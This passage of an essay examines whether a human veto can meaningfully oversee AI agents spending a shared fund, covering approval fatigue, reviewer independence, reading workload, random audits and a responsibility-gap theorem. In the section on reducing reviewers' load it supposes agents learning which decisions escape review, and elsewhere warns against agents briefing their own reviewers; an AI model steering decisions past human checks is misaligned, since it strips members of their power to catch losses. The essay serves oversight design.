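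If each of the twenty members had the testers' 13.6% chance of noticing a bad payment, independently of the others, at least one would notice about 95% of the time. The chance that at least eleven, a majority, would notice is about one in 67,000. Even with a 5% catch rate, at least one member would notice 64% of the time. A majority veto therefore depends on the first person who sees a problem being able to alert the others, perhaps with a flag that sends all members a second notice. Members' lapses of attention would coincide more often than this calculation assumes, especially if everyone had read the same misleading summary.

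People are more willing to disagree about larger choices. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, since they involve more guesses about what the user wants. Either explanation gives the fund a reason to put a monthly spending plan to its members and send them as few notices as possible about individual payments.

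### Stepping in before it is too late

Some users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent, ready to interrupt it. This is closer to a veto, because the work continues unless somebody acts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions that found more of this behaviour among experienced users. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. It also reports that interruptions rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

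This is the most encouraging evidence that people can supervise by exception, but it doesn't establish that they interrupted the right actions, or did so before any damage. A programmer watching one agent work on their own project also has more reason to pay attention than one of twenty people who share a fund. The programmer can often undo a bad edit, while the fund may never get its $50,000 back.

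### Informed, independent and able to act

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what a human reviewer needs to make a real difference, and concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarizes the passage as saying that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, without simply absorbing the system's. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act in the time available.

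The committee had automated decisions about individuals in mind, but its conditions also suit a veto. Members of the shared fund have the power to act, but their independence is less secure. If the notice opens with the agents' vote of 80 to 0 and an agent's summary of the reasons, members start from the agents' view. Monolith displays the agents' result first so that everyone can see what the human votes changed. The fund could keep that benefit and protect members' independence by asking members for an initial opinion before showing them the agents' vote.

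The Tech Policy Press article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment". Its author has run experiments on human and algorithmic expertise. Crick cites a similar argument from Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022. Green found that the policies often relied on people to do things that evidence suggests people can't do reliably, and that the policies could give false reassurance about flawed systems.

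A veto can also fall short of this standard because people may play no part in a decision they had the power to stop. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* quotes a briefing on a UK data bill under which a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". On a plain reading, a payment that went out because nobody opened the notice would count as solely automated, even though twenty people had ten days to block it.

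The committee's recommendations are not law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

### Fifty hours of reading a day

Good information and independence don't help people who have no time to read the decisions. Suppose the agents make 500 decisions a day and a person needs six minutes to judge each one. One person would need 50 hours to review a single day's decisions. If eleven people each had to find the faults for themselves, they would need 550 hours in total.

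| Who reads | Hours per person each day | Total hours each day |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 50 | 50 |
| Eleven people each read everything | 50 | 550 |
| Twenty people divide the list | 2.5 | 50 |
| Seven people each read the same random tenth | 5 | 35 |
| Seven people each read the same twenty selected decisions | 2 | 14 |

The first two arrangements are impossible. Dividing the list is possible, but only one person then reads each decision. That person may be tired and can't block anything without persuading ten others.

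Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) reach the same conclusion about prior approval in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They argue that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer facing "a wall of context under time pressure" may only rubber-stamp them. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but simple arithmetic supports their claim about the number of requests.

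### Giving people less to read, and more help

A longer veto window helps members who are away or who want to investigate a contractor, but it can't fix a permanent shortage of readers. If each of the twenty people reads for an hour a day and no two read the same decision, they cover 200 of each day's 500 decisions. The other 300 go unread however long the window is. A long window also delays urgent repairs.

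The fund could instead send a payment only after the window had closed and a minimum number of people, say five, had opened the notice. If nobody vetoed the payment, at least some people would have seen the proposal and let it pass. But people can open a notice without reading it, and payments would be delayed when too few people opened the notice in time.

People could save more time by reviewing only payments that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse. The selection has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones, because steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step may be innocent, but a reviewer who sees only the email can't know that the agent read the database first. In the fund, a reviewer should see three modest payments to one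 contractor together.

Agents may learn which decisions escape review, so reviewers should select some decisions at random. If they read a random tenth of all decisions, a single bad payment has a 90% chance of going unread, but the chance that ten bad payments all go unread is only 35%. Random checks therefore help against repeated abuse but do little against one large theft, which the size limit has to catch.

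The fund could also pay a randomly drawn panel to do the reading. At $30 an hour, seven people who each spend two hours on twenty selected decisions would cost $420 a day. That is easier to justify for a fund that makes $50,000 payments than for one that mostly makes small purchases. Pay gets people to attend but doesn't keep them alert, so planted proposals would be useful here too. Stopping after twenty decisions also keeps the panel well below the fifty requests after which Anthropic's testers caught so little.

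To cope with people's limited attention, Ford (2025) recommended in a talk that decisions use citizens' assemblies and similar small, representative groups, partly because their members can examine outside information together. Ford also suggested letting people delegate their votes to someone with more expertise. Members of the fund could delegate their veto to another person, so that a human would still hold it. But a few popular delegates might end up with most of the veto power, much as a tenth of voters hold most of the power in DAOs, and an attacker would then need to deceive or bribe only those few.

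### Who briefs the reviewers

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the veto, so the agents whose decision is under review shouldn't write it. A person, or an agent built on a different model, could write it instead. The fund might also ask for two briefings, one for the payment and one against, so each writer has a reason to expose what the other left out.

Schneider's suspicion that people would end up managing the bots applies to the human-only veto. Most proposals put a bot in the middle of the process, to summarize a discussion or guide a policy, and treat it as a neutral official. Schneider thinks biases from its training and design could undermine that neutrality, so somebody has to check its work.

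How much effort the summaries shift or save depends on how often people check them. Suppose a one-minute summary replaces six minutes of reading. Reading the 500 summaries then takes 8.3 hours a day, compared with 50 hours for the originals. Checking a tenth of them against the originals adds five hours, for a total of 13.3. If people have to check half, the total is 33.3 hours. The saving disappears only when they check about five summaries in six. Schneider may therefore be too pessimistic about reading time, although this calculation leaves out the work of choosing, instructing and correcting the bot.

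Schneider has since had a partial and reluctant change of mind. A community could write a constitution in ordinary language and let an agent run its online space by it, including any votes or vetoes it provides for. Members wouldn't need to program anything, and a supermajority could override the agent. This might suit a community that now depends on a single administrator, but it is a poor fit for a human-only veto because an agent would interpret the rule meant to restrain agents. If eleven objections arrive, a fixed program cancels the payment, while an agent might decide that two weren't serious.

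### Whether a person with a veto can be responsible

Suppose the payment goes out and the contractor disappears with the money. Some members will want to blame the people who could have blocked it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem that seems to offer those people a defence. It treats responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the people and agents involved, under four conditions:

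| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those whose actions affect the outcome get a share |
| Foreseeability | Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome when they acted |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share reaches a set minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. It scores each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72.

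Let Λ (lambda) be the lowest score among the agents in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in a loop can foresee an outcome that the loop produces with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares can't add up to more than n(1 − Λ). The four conditions therefore conflict when

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the limit on Λ is two thirds. If Λ is 0.72, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, which leaves at least 16% of the responsibility with nobody. Audits and oversight boards can't remove the gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

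The result depends on the assumptions that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a person would approve and what the agent prefers, that the members' reactions to one another settle into a single stable pattern, and that anyone who can affect an outcome can to some extent foresee it, and vice versa. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this confirms the model is internally consistent but doesn't test it on real systems.

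The theorem doesn't apply without a loop, however autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of officials who review everything their AI systems produce before acting on it, while the systems get no feedback during that decision. A single payment from the shared fund also runs one way. The agents vote, the people object or stay silent, and the program pays or cancels. A loop appears if the agents rewrite the payment in response to early objections, but the fund could forbid such changes until the window closes.

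Even in a loop, the theorem doesn't reduce a person's responsibility to zero. At a Λ of 0.72, each person could still bear up to 28%. Even at that maximum, 16% of the responsibility is left unassigned, which is a problem for a court that wants to divide the whole loss, but it doesn't excuse anybody from their own share.

The limit on foresight also can't be right as stated. The payment either goes out or it doesn't, so a member's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 1, and at least one must be 0.5 or higher. But if a loop decides the matter and Λ is 0.72, the theorem caps both at 0.28. The mistake in the proof is to infer that every outcome is improbable from a lack of information about the agents. A member who knows nothing about the agents can still predict that a payment will go out if 95 in 100 do. The argument may hold for rare outcomes that nobody could foresee, but the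 general claim needs a different proof.

The foreseeability condition is also open to a moral objection. Suppose a member sees a 10% chance that the contractor is a fraud, could easily have the payment blocked, and does nothing. The condition limits that member's share of responsibility to 10%. Many people would judge the member more harshly, because the fault lies in accepting a risk that was easy to avoid. Shares also don't have to add up to 1. If two people could each have prevented a loss, both can be fully responsible for it, and courts sometimes hold each of several defendants liable for the whole amount. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite that legal rule as a precedent for shared accountability. They also note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

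The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a person with a veto can bear responsibility. But each of the twenty members can bear only limited responsibility, because none of them can block a payment alone. A member who read the notice and saw the danger is to blame if they told nobody, but has done their part if they sent an objection and warned the others, even if only nine people joined in.

Lack of time is a better defence than the theorem, because a member with fifty hours of decisions to read that day couldn't have been expected to find this one. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that a group can always make the shares of blame add up by assigning the remainder to a human overseer, whether or not that person could affect or foresee the outcome. A veto over 500 decisions a day would put all twenty members in that position. If the fund wants to hold them responsible for staying silent, it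 has to send them no more decisions than they can read.
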